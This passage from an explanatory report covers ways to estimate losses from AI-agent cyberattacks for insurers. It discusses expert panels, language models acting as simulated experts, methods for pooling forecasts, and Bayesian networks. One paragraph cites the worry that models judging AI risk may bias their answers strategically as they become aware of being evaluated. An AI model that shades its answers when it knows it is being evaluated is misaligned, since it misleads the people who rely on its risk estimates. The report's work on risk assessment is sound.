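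The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or things that change slowly. This helps to explain why simple rules did so well. The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Those who thought an AI catastrophe likely were not noticeably more or less accurate than those who thought it very unlikely, so an insurer can't use these scores to decide which group to believe.

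The problem is smaller for the invented population than for a single bank. A bank with a 0.4 percent annual chance of a large loss would need centuries of records to check that figure. A thousand banks with the same chance should have about four losses a year, so a few years of counts could be enough to show that an estimate is ten times too low. Those counts would still be of little use for estimating the chance of a year in which one faulty model causes losses at hundreds of the banks.

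### Adjusting the panel

The safest response to slow forecasts is to ask for the risk at several levels of AI capability and estimate separately when each level will arrive. For the invented firms, the experts would give the expected losses if no capable hacking agent is free to download, if one is, and perhaps if one is available only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The organisers would set the probability of each case from recent test results, which they can update every month. Extending the trend is a reasonable starting point, though people can disagree about which one. Todd attributes many of his errors to placing his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

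Alexander points out that conditional answers do not isolate causes. If a capable agent becomes free to download, that may be partly because governments have stopped restricting such releases, and the same governments may also be doing less to catch criminals. The eight losses the experts predict would then include the effect of weaker policing. An insurer predicting claims can use the number as it stands, but a developer deciding whether to release the agent can't, because some of those losses would happen even without the release.

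Every estimate should have an expiry date. The virology forecast was out of date within months, and the three-hour task came eight months before the end of the period. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Six months seems a sensible limit for the invented panel. The estimate should expire earlier if a named event occurs, such as the free release of a model that completes a particular simulated attack on a bank. Experts should see the latest test results on the day they answer, because a briefing can go out of date while the survey is still open.

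A six-month limit is awkward for an insurer that sells one-year policies. It can base its initial price on the average over the capability levels, then price later policies using the revised estimate. If a free AI agent appears in March, the expected losses for new customers rise from four a year to eight, but the insurer still has to honour the policies it sold in January at the old price.

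## Using language models as panel members

If estimates expire after six months, the organisers need a new panel twice a year, and a three-round Delphi study typically lasts three to four months. A full set of risk models also needs far more estimates than the six from the invented panel. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks require thousands, according to Murray and colleagues. Some organisers have therefore tried asking language models to answer in place of the experts.

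In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise with five simulated experts. Their version took 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

### How to simulate a panel

A simulated expert is a language model told to answer as a particular kind of specialist. SaferAI used five. One was a "Red Team Operator" who has led practice attacks on Fortune 500 companies and cares about what works in real environments.

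For each estimate, the prompt supplies the persona, the value of the factor without AI, and the hacking task that defines the level of AI capability, as in the human panel. The model first breaks the task into steps and works out what else an AI that could solve it would be capable of. It then gives a first estimate, considers what its range would imply in practice, and gives a final one. SaferAI averages the five personas' answers. It tried a second round but found it made little difference to quality. One human specialist then checked all the results for implausible values.

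Lorenz and Fritz kept the second round. In their version the language model also acts as mediator and writes the anonymous summary that the personas see before they revise their estimates.

### SaferAI's comparison with people

Murray and colleagues gave simulated experts, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ransomware model that their nine human experts had worked on. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent.

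These gaps multiply, so if two quantities are each 70 percent lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, or about one-eleventh. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was up to ten times the simulated experts' estimate, or more. For the invented firms, cutting attempts per firm from two a year to 0.6 would reduce the expected number of losses from four to 1.2, and the expected annual loss per firm from $100,000 to $30,000.

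The human answers aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts gave less weight to high scores on Cybench because its tasks come from hacking competitions. A human specialist could reasonably agree with that reasoning. In an earlier SaferAI test, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups.

Two other results are more worrying. The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the humans' did, which could mean that they agreed for good reasons or that the five personas were hardly different. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they were told in the prompt that this AI could do all the easier tasks too. SaferAI may have ranked the tasks incorrectly. The humans also saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder.

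### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested the simulated panel on questions with known answers. They used three hacking benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, for which researchers have published the success rates of 10 to 16 AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other rates and descriptions of the agents. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

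Part of this is easy to achieve, since predicting the average for the same type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79 on BountyBench. On Cybench, which is a better test, the correlation was near zero when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions and above 0.85 when they restored them, so the models were using the evidence.

Predicting benchmark scores accurately does not validate a panel's estimates of attack probability. The panel could estimate a hidden score from the scores of similar agents on the same test, but there are no comparable attack rates to work from. The probability of an attack on banks also depends on whether criminals want to attack them and how the banks respond, neither of which affects a benchmark score. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a panel whose estimates were all a tenth of the true rates would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

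Errors on Cybench averaged about 5 percentage points, which is small for a success rate of 40 percent. One of the invented firms had a 0.4 percent annual chance of a large loss, and an error of 5 points would be more than ten times that probability. Lorenz and Fritz treat the benchmark tests as a minimum that any reliable estimator has to pass, and accept that passing them does not prove an estimator reliable.

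They also compared simulated panels with two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study, which had asked how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. The two human panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first panel's by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. GPT-5.1's result looks good partly because the human panels disagreed so much. Its answers must differ from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which human panel was right.

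A later version of the paper adds the repeat of SaferAI's ransomware exercise. The table shows the median second-round answers for the most capable AI. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| Factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
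| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,400 | 158,000 |

A panel organiser who used Claude instead of GPT would get an estimate of 19 times as many attacks. The models' written reasons don't explain the difference, because both cited the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. No standard correction would help either, because SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower quantities than people did, while Lorenz and Fritz's panel gave much higher ones. The two panels ran on different Claude models.

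Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with human experts three times, the last time on melting ice sheets. They found that the panels stayed close to the experts on questions near a known baseline but diverged from them on questions further away. The frequency of AI agent incidents is far from any known baseline.

### The forecasting record

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams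 gave to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A gap of 0.26 points means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 0.3 percent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or 18 percent less probability. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer of 2026. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots didn't help.

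Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September. No AI had won the cup before. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

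The winning systems are more complex than a simulated panel. The bot that won the spring 2026 contest runs several kinds of news search at once and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus reports that a much simpler bot, which used GPT-5.1 with a news search and a fixed prompt, came 18th out of 173.

These contests provide almost no evidence about forecasting rare events. The spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares, and a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. The professionals and bots had only 99 questions in common. Even if all 99 had concerned rare events, they would have been too few to check the forecasts.

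Some bots may be unsuited to rare events by design. Most winning bots set a minimum and a maximum for their predictions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). That makes sense in a contest, where one confident mistake can badly hurt a bot's score. But suppose a bot has a minimum of 1 percent and an insurer asks it about each of the 1,000 firms separately. Its predictions would add up to at least ten expected losses, even if the evidence pointed to four.

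Many questions about AI agents are also conditional. Alexander writes that we still need to learn how much worse AI forecasters do on these.

### Shared errors

Five personas of one language model are more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. In the repeat of the ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. For the malware question, Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", which changed the average answer by only 2 to 3 points.

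Adding personas therefore does little to reduce the panel's error. If the correlation between personas' errors is 0.9 (an invented figure), averaging five personas' estimates leaves 96 percent of one persona's error, and averaging 100 leaves 95 percent. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between different models, rather than by the final spread within a panel.

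A shared error can survive discussion, as it did on the ransom question. SaferAI's briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and said that 30 percent of victims pay. The risk model counts the chance of payment as a separate step, so experts should have started from $550,000, as the humans did. With each language model, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000, which counts the chance of payment twice. In the Claude panel, the mediator then reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. That expert, the only persona with the right starting point, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000.

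A starting point of $165,000 is exactly 70 percent below $550,000, so the same mistake might explain some of the low quantities in SaferAI's own comparison. That is only a guess, because SaferAI used a different language model and different prompts.

### Known answers and conflicts of interest

Organisers can use the classical model to score a language model on calibration questions, as they would a person. The language model can answer 200 questions as easily as ten, which would make its score depend much less on luck. But its training data may already contain the answers.

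Lorenz and Fritz used Cybench, the oldest of their benchmarks, to check whether the models were remembering scores instead of predicting them. When the models had to state the scores from memory, their errors were 13 to 19 percentage points, about three to four times as large as with the full evidence. The full-evidence errors rose only slightly, to between 5 and 7 points, for results published after the models' training data ended. So memory doesn't explain the good predictions on Cybench. It might still explain good predictions of old patch times or exploitation counts, so an organiser should score a language model only on results that come out after the model has answered.

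A language model may also have to estimate the danger of systems like itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this "epistemic circularity" and warns that models' answers may become more biased, perhaps strategically, as models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated. Bias could also arise more simply, because developers choose the training that shapes how a model discusses AI risk.

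One Claude model gave lower estimates than the human experts and another gave far higher ones, so the comparisons show no consistent bias towards low numbers, but two models are too few to rule it out. The organisers could treat a language model like an employee of the company that made it, and show the result with and without its answers. They could also ask the model the same question about a team of human hackers with the same skill, speed and cost as the AI agent. If its estimate changes a lot and its written reasons don't explain why, the model is probably reacting to the mention of AI.

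### What the evidence supports

The best-supported use of language models is testing a questionnaire before people see it. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded an ambiguous question about ransom, every persona's first estimate was within 6 percent of $550,000. An $11 trial with language models can reveal this kind of ambiguity before twelve specialists spend a month on the questions. It can't replace a trial with a few people, because the wording that confuses language models may differ from the wording that confuses people.

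Language models can also help check whether experts' answers are coherent. Lorenz and Fritz used one to sort 1,862 written rationales by type of argument for about $12. For the invented panel, a model could flag an expert who gave reasons to expect more attacks but lowered their estimate. A person should check each flag, since SaferAI's simulated experts made the same kind of error.

It is reasonable to let a language model estimate a factor that is a probability with a known baseline and has little influence on the total. If the success rate for the invented firms were 15 percent too low, the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison, the estimate would fall from four losses to 3.4, a small change within a range of 0.4 to 10. Small errors in several factors would still multiply. People should estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts, because simulated experts differed most from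 humans and from each other on those factors.

The evidence doesn't support replacing the human panel with language models. Nobody has shown that simulated experts can estimate the frequency of attacks. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight. Policymakers may also trust a language model's estimate less than a person's, even when the model forecasts better.

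For the invented firms, the organisers could run simulated panels using models from at least two developers and keep the answers hidden until the twelve members have given their first private estimates. If the simulated panels produce an estimate of 15 losses and the members expect four, the facilitator can raise the arguments for 15 in the discussion. The organisers would report the simulated answers separately and not count them as votes. They could also rerun the simulated panels every month with the latest evidence and reconvene the human panel early if the simulated estimates change sharply.

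## Combining the estimates and putting them into the loss model

A loss model needs one distribution for the number of losses, but an elicitation produces several. The invented panel gave twelve second-round answers, and the analyst also has the starting range of 0.4 to 10 losses a year from comparable events. How the analyst combines these estimates can change an insurer's premium severalfold.

### Pooling three probabilities

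Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an AI agent will cause a large loss at a particular bank next year, and answer 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. Their average is 3.7 percent and their median is 1 percent. Another common rule works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability:

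pooled odds = (0.1/99.9 × 1/99 × 10/90)^(1/3) = 0.0104, which is a probability of 1.03 percent

This is the geometric mean of odds. For a $100 million loss, the average gives an expected loss of $3.7 million, while the other two rules give about $1 million.

The right rule depends partly on what the experts know. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that geometric pooling suits experts who all have the same information. If each expert has private information, they favour multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. With n experts who started from the same prior and then found independent evidence, the formula is:

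pooled odds = product of the experts' odds / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

| Rule | Pooled probability | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.7% | One expert is right, but nobody knows which |
| Median | 1% | Some answers may be badly wrong |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.03% | The experts share the same information |
| Multiplication, from a prior of 1% | 1.1% | Each expert has separate evidence |
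| Multiplication, from a prior of 0.1% | 53% | Each expert has separate evidence |

The last row follows from its assumptions, although it looks absurd. If all three experts started at 0.1 percent, the first learned nothing that changed the estimate, while the other two each found strong evidence of a higher risk. Two independent pieces of evidence justify a higher probability than either of those experts gave. But if both had read the same threat report, the formula would count it twice. Security specialists read many of the same reports, so multiplication is rarely safe for a panel like this one.

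Dietrich and List think averaging can be justified as a fair compromise between people, but not as a way to combine their evidence. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample. If one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert that is, the average is exactly right.

The essay also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions, which matters a lot for rare, large losses. If the first expert lowers their answer from 0.1 percent to one in a million, the average is still 3.7 percent, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.1 percent. One overconfident expert could therefore cut an insurer's expected loss by 90 percent. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the average has the opposite weakness. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth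 says one in 10, the average is about one in 100.

The geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent when there are more than two outcomes. In another of the essay's examples, three experts each give 50 percent to a different one of three outcomes and 25 percent to each of the others. The rule gives every outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. The analyst can rescale the figures to add up to 100, but then the probability of one outcome depends on which others the organisers asked about. This is inconvenient for a loss model, which has many possible outcomes.

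Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the geometric mean as the default because it beat the average and the median in the two large evaluations of forecasts he knew of. But he would use the average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and something like the median when the analyst can't exclude badly calibrated outliers. In reply to a reader, he also preferred the average for estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude, because the possibility of a fat tail dominated the uncertainty.

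An insurer of rare, large losses is in much the same position, so the average seems the better default. But the average is only as good as the highest answers, so the organisers should check the reasons behind those first. Sevilla also notes that the weights seem to matter much more than the pooling rule.

### Mixing distributions

The panel's members gave whole distributions rather than single probabilities. The classical model's weighted average of those distributions is called a mixture.

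Averaging the experts' 5% values, medians and 95% values separately can give a range that all the experts consider very unlikely. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, so the averaged range is 5 to 6. A mixture of the two distributions spreads the probability over both experts' ranges.

The same thing happens with experts A and B from the invented panel, whose ranges were 0.5 to 40 and 15 to 25. Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives a range of 7.75 to 32.5, which implies a 5 percent chance of fewer than 7.75 losses. But A thinks a number that low is more likely than not, and an equally weighted mixture puts the chance at 28 percent.

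The shortcut doesn't change the average, because the average of a mixture is the average of the experts' averages. An insurer can therefore use the shortcut to calculate an expected loss, but not to decide how much capital to hold.

Mixing can also make losses at different firms correlated in the pooled opinion, even when every expert considers them independent. Dietrich and List mention this as an objection to averaging. Suppose the three experts above give the same answers for a second bank, and each regards the two banks' losses as independent. The averaged chance that both suffer a loss is 0.34 percent, whereas multiplying 3.7 percent by itself gives 0.14 percent. The higher figure is the right one for an insurer, because a loss at the first bank would be evidence that the expert who said 10 percent was right, which would make the second bank look riskier too.

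### Merging the panel with comparable events

The starting range has a middle value of 2 losses a year. The panel's median is 5, with a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 40, after the organisers weighted its members by their scores on calibration questions. If these were independent measurements, the analyst could average them on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise one. This would give a middle value of about 2.8 and a range of 0.75 to 10, narrower than either original range.

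However, the facilitator showed the panel the starting range during the discussion, so the second-round answers already take it into account. Combining the two would count the insurers' claims data twice, which would pull the estimate towards 2 and make it look far more certain than it is. The panel's 5 should therefore replace the 2.

The analyst can still check the panel's estimate against the starting range, which was based on human intruders causing 40 large losses a year and agents causing 1 to 25 percent as many. The panel's median implies 12.5 percent, which is well within the range. The upper end of the panel's estimate implies that agents will cause as many large losses in 2027 as people do now. The analyst should look for a good argument for that in the written reasons, especially since expert A has almost all the weight.

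Withholding the range from the panel until after the first round would not make the first-round answers independent of it, because the claims specialists already know the claims data. Using each source for a different factor is cleaner. The analyst could take the figure of 40 losses from the claims data and ask the panel only for the agent share. SaferAI's model similarly uses the experts' value for each factor with AI, without averaging it with the baseline.

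An analyst who doubts that the panel paid enough attention to the base rate could mix the two distributions with equal weight. The average would be about 8 losses a year, compared with 3.2 for the starting range and 13.5 for the panel. The mixture still counts some evidence twice, but it keeps the upper end high.

### The running example in dollars

The invented losses so far average $25 million, but they leave out the rare intrusion that nearly destroys a firm. Suppose one loss in every 65 is $1 billion and the other 64 average $25 million. The mean rises to $40 million, and the $1 billion loss accounts for almost two-fifths of it.

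| Panel's estimate (invented) | Losses a year among 1,000 firms | Expected annual loss per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% value | 0.5 | $20,000 |
| Median | 5 | $200,000 |
| Average | 13.5 | $540,000 |
| 95% value | 40 | $1.6 million |

The middle estimate is therefore $200,000 per firm, with a range of $20,000 to $1.6 million. But an insurer that charged $200,000 would expect to lose money, because the panel's average is almost three times its median. If A's probability is spread on a logarithmic scale instead, the average is about 11 losses, or $440,000 per firm. A good report includes both the median and the average and shows which one the premium is based on.

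### Simulating the loss

These multiplications are easy because the example has only two factors. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten, each with its own uncertainty, so Murray and colleagues combine them by simulation. They first fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value:

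average = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

The computer then picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probabilities of the successive steps and the damage per attack. The experts estimated each step's probability assuming the attackers had completed the previous step, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent. Repeating this process many times gives a distribution of the annual loss. SaferAI picks each expert equally often, but an organiser who uses performance weights would pick them in proportion to those weights.

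Drawing all the factors in a run from the same expert keeps that expert's errors together. Suppose an optimist expects one attempt per firm per year and a success rate of one in 1,000, while a pessimist expects four attempts and one in 250. Among 1,000 firms, the optimist expects one loss a year and the pessimist 16, for an average of 8.5. If each factor were drawn from a separately chosen expert, half of the runs would combine one expert's attempts with the other's success rate and give an expected four losses. The average would fall to 6.25, and the two extreme results would come up half as often.

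The width of the ranges also affects the average. A PERT distribution with a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 40 has an average of 8. With the same most likely value but a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 5, the average is only 2.3. This seems to have distorted some of SaferAI's results. In two of its nine models, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the average. Anyone comparing two scenarios should check whether the ranges changed along with the most likely values.

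SaferAI's results describe uncertainty about the expected annual loss, not how much the actual loss varies from year to year. An insurer also needs the second layer of simulation that Murray and colleagues mention as a possible extension in their methodology paper. Each run would draw a rate from the panel's distribution, then a number of losses given that rate, then a size for each loss.

For the invented panel, random variation in the number of losses raises the standard deviation, a measure of spread, only from 13.6 to 14.1, because the uncertainty about the rate is already so large. (If the experts' ranges described the actual count instead of the underlying rate, the analyst should skip the random draw of the count, since their answers would already include this variation.) The size of each loss matters much more. A year with five losses has about a 7 percent chance of including a $1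 billion loss, which would raise the total from around $125 million to $1.1 billion.

### Updating the model with a Bayesian network

An analyst can use a Bayesian network to update the estimate as new test results and incidents arrive. The network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity directly influences another. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When the analyst enters an observation at one node, software recalculates the probabilities at all the others. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks with AI test scores at the top.

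In a small invented network, the first node is whether criminals already have the capable hacking agent from the earlier example, in which an expert gave it a one-in-three chance and expected eight losses with it and two without. A second node is whether firms report a surge of near misses in the first quarter. The expert gives this a 60 percent chance if criminals have the agent and 15 percent if they don't. If a surge occurs,

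P(criminals have the agent) = (1/3 × 0.60) / (1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.15) = 2/3

The expected number of losses rises to six if a surge occurs. If not, the probability falls to 19 percent and the expected number of losses to 3.1. The panel doesn't have to meet again in either case, because its members have already said how they would interpret the evidence.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend these networks for deciding when the cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. AI companies' current thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, often in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". A network could connect those capabilities to the probability of harm, and it can combine test results, incident data and expert estimates. Other researchers have built a version of FAIR as one of these networks.

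To combine expert estimates with data, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose the panel estimates that one intrusion attempt in 500 succeeds, and the analyst decides to count this as two successes in 1,000 attempts. The firms then record four successes in 500 real attempts, so the combined rate is 6/1,500, or one in 250. If the analyst had instead counted the estimate as ten successes in 5,000 attempts, the combined rate would be 14/5,500, or about one in 393. The choice of weight has a large effect on the result, and no formula determines what the weight should be. The experts must also not have heard about the real attempts before giving their estimates, or the analyst will again count the same evidence twice.

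Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks simplify reality and that analysts have to review the arrows regularly, as well as the numbers. They also warn that industry reports, a major source of baselines, may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. An analyst can combine networks with simulation, as SaferAI does by running simulations on a network using experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they present networks as an alternative to simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data.

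### Losses with a shared cause

The table shows how much a flaw in a shared AI model or program can matter. It compares three hypothetical cases in which the firms together suffer an average of five losses a year, at $40 million each. In all three, the expected loss is $200 million a year, or $200,000 per firm.

| How losses arrive (invented) | Chance of no losses in a year | Chance of 50 or more | Total loss in a 1-in-100 year |
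|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.7% | almost zero | $440 million |
| Four independent losses a year, plus a flaw that hits 50 firms once in 50 years | 1.8% | 2% | $2.2 billion |
| One independent loss a year, plus a flaw that hits 200 firms once in 50 years | 36% | 2% | $8 billion |

The insurer in the bottom row would have no claims in more than a third of years and might conclude that it was charging too much. But to survive a 1-in-100 year, it would need about 18 times as much money as the insurer in the top row.

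The panel's average should already include these events, because the question counts every firm an attack reaches. Its 90 percent range is much less informative about them, because an event that happens once in 50 years lies in the top 5 percent of outcomes, above the highest value the experts gave. A PERT distribution may exclude such an event altogether, because it has a fixed maximum. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

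In a Bayesian network, the analyst can represent a shared flaw as one node with arrows to all the firms that depend on the same product. If there is no identifiable cause, the analyst can instead link the losses with a copula, a formula that makes quantities rise and fall together without changing the distribution of each one. SaferAI left copulas out to keep its model simple. A named cause is also more useful to an insurer than a copula, because the insurer can find out which clients use the product and limit how many of them it covers.

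To fill in such a node, the organisers of the invented panel would also need to ask how likely it is that a single flaw or agent causes large losses at 50 or more of the 1,000 firms in 2027, and how many firms it would hit if that happened. The analyst would then subtract the expected losses from this shared cause from the panel's average and simulate the rest as independent. If a shared flaw had a 2 percent chance of causing 50 losses, for example, it would account for one of the five expected losses, leaving four to simulate independently. Adding the shared loss to the original five would count it twice and raise each firm's expected loss from $200,000 to $240,000.

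## Testing an estimate before the event has happened

Waiting to count the losses would test the invented panel's estimate, but the investigators won't settle the count for 2027 until March 2029, after the insurer has priced its policies for 2028 and 2029. A year without losses may also prove very little.

### What a quiet period can prove

Suppose one analyst puts a firm's chance of a large loss at 1 percent a year, and another puts it at 5 percent. If the firm gets through a year without a loss, the evidence favours the lower estimate by 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04 to 1. Every further quiet year multiplies the ratio by the same amount, so the number of firm-years needed to reach 20 to 1 is:

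(0.99 / 0.95)ⁿ = 20

n = ln(20) / ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 73

A single bank would have to wait 73 years. A hundred banks together provide 73 firm-years of evidence in about nine months, but only if their risks are independent. If all 100 run the same AI model and would all suffer a loss together, a year without losses across them provides no more evidence than a year without a loss at one bank.

A ratio of 20 to 1 also measures only the new evidence. A regulator who first thought 5 percent was ten times as likely to be correct as 1 percent would then favour 1 percent by just 2 to 1.

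The 1,000 invented firms supply plenty of firm-years, but shared causes can make them misleading. A year without a large loss favours an average of one independent loss a year over an average of five by about 55 to 1. But it is almost no evidence against the earlier case, where the average is also five but comes from one independent loss a year plus a shared flaw that hits 200 firms once in 50 years. The chance of a year without a large loss is 36 percent with the flaw and 37 percent without it, so the count can't separate the two cases, even though the shared flaw could bankrupt the insurer.

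### Scoring a forecast when nothing happens

The same shortage of evidence limits scoring rules. The table compares forecasts of 0.1 percent and 1 percent for one firm in one year. Lower scores are better.

| Score | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, event | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
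| Logarithmic, event | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If nothing happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent differ by only one ten-thousandth on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in logarithmic scores is about 90 times as large. Adding up the logarithmic gaps over many firm-years and raising e to the total gives the ratio by which the evidence favours one forecaster over the other. For forecasts of 1 and 5 percent, the gap in a year without an incident is 0.041. Over 73 firm-years this adds up to 3.0, and e³ is about 20. The logarithmic score is therefore another form of the firm-years calculation and provides no evidence beyond what is in the record.

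The Brier score also has a drawback for insurers, because it measures a forecast's error in percentage points, whereas the error in a premium depends on the ratio of the forecast to the true risk. If the true risk is 0.5 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent gets a better Brier score in the long run than a forecast of 1 percent, because it is off by 0.4 points instead of 0.5. But it would make the premium a fifth of what it should be, while the 1 percent forecast would only double it. The 1 percent forecast gets the better logarithmic score in the long run.

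The weakness of the logarithmic score is that it depends heavily on each event. When comparing forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent, one loss outweighs about 250 firm-years without a loss, so a single doubtful ruling on whether an agent was responsible could reverse the result. A forecaster who answers exactly zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

One outcome can be very weak evidence of which estimate was better. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 132 forecasters gave a 0.4 percent chance that such an attack would occur before 2025. No such attack occurred, which favours their estimate over one of 4 percent by only 1.04 to 1.

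### Tests that can start now

Six kinds of test can check an estimate before the event has happened. All are better at finding mistakes than at confirming that the estimate is right.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the panel's own answers | Numbers that can't all be right | Which number is wrong |
| A second, independent panel | How much the result depends on who answered | Errors that both panels share |
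| Intermediate quantities that resolve soon | Wrong beliefs about attackers, defences or AI | Whether good forecasts of these carry over to the target |
| Past forecasts repeated with later information withheld | Whether the method would have coped with earlier surprises | Whether AI agents will behave like earlier threats |
| Removing one expert or changing one assumption | Which inputs control the result | Whether those inputs are right |
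| Review by a hostile expert | Missing attack routes and weak arguments | How large the error is |

Coherence is the easiest property to check. A specific kind of incident can't be more likely than the broader category that contains it, a longer period can't carry less risk than a shorter one inside it, and losses over $100 million can't be more common than losses over $10 million. The worm forecasts by Halstead and Righetti failed a coherence check when two question formats gave very different damage totals. Passing is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because a panel could make all its small probabilities ten times too high and still be coherent.

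Some sets of answers pass the simple checks but fail a closer one. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes AIRO, a dashboard on which four language models estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Period from September 2026 | Any cause | Caused by AI | Other causes |
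|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| To the end of 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| To the end of 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 2.5% |

The risk from AI never exceeds the total risk, and the cumulative risk is always higher over longer periods. But the risk from other causes is 0.03 percent in the first year, then averages about 0.18 percent a year until 2030 and 0.09 percent a year after that. It is hard to see why the risk of nuclear war or a natural pandemic should rise sixfold after twelve months and later halve. Part of the jump may be an artefact of taking the median of four models for each figure, and AI could also contribute to a war without being counted as its cause. Still, the one-year figure may be too low.

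### Comparing two panels on AI catastrophe

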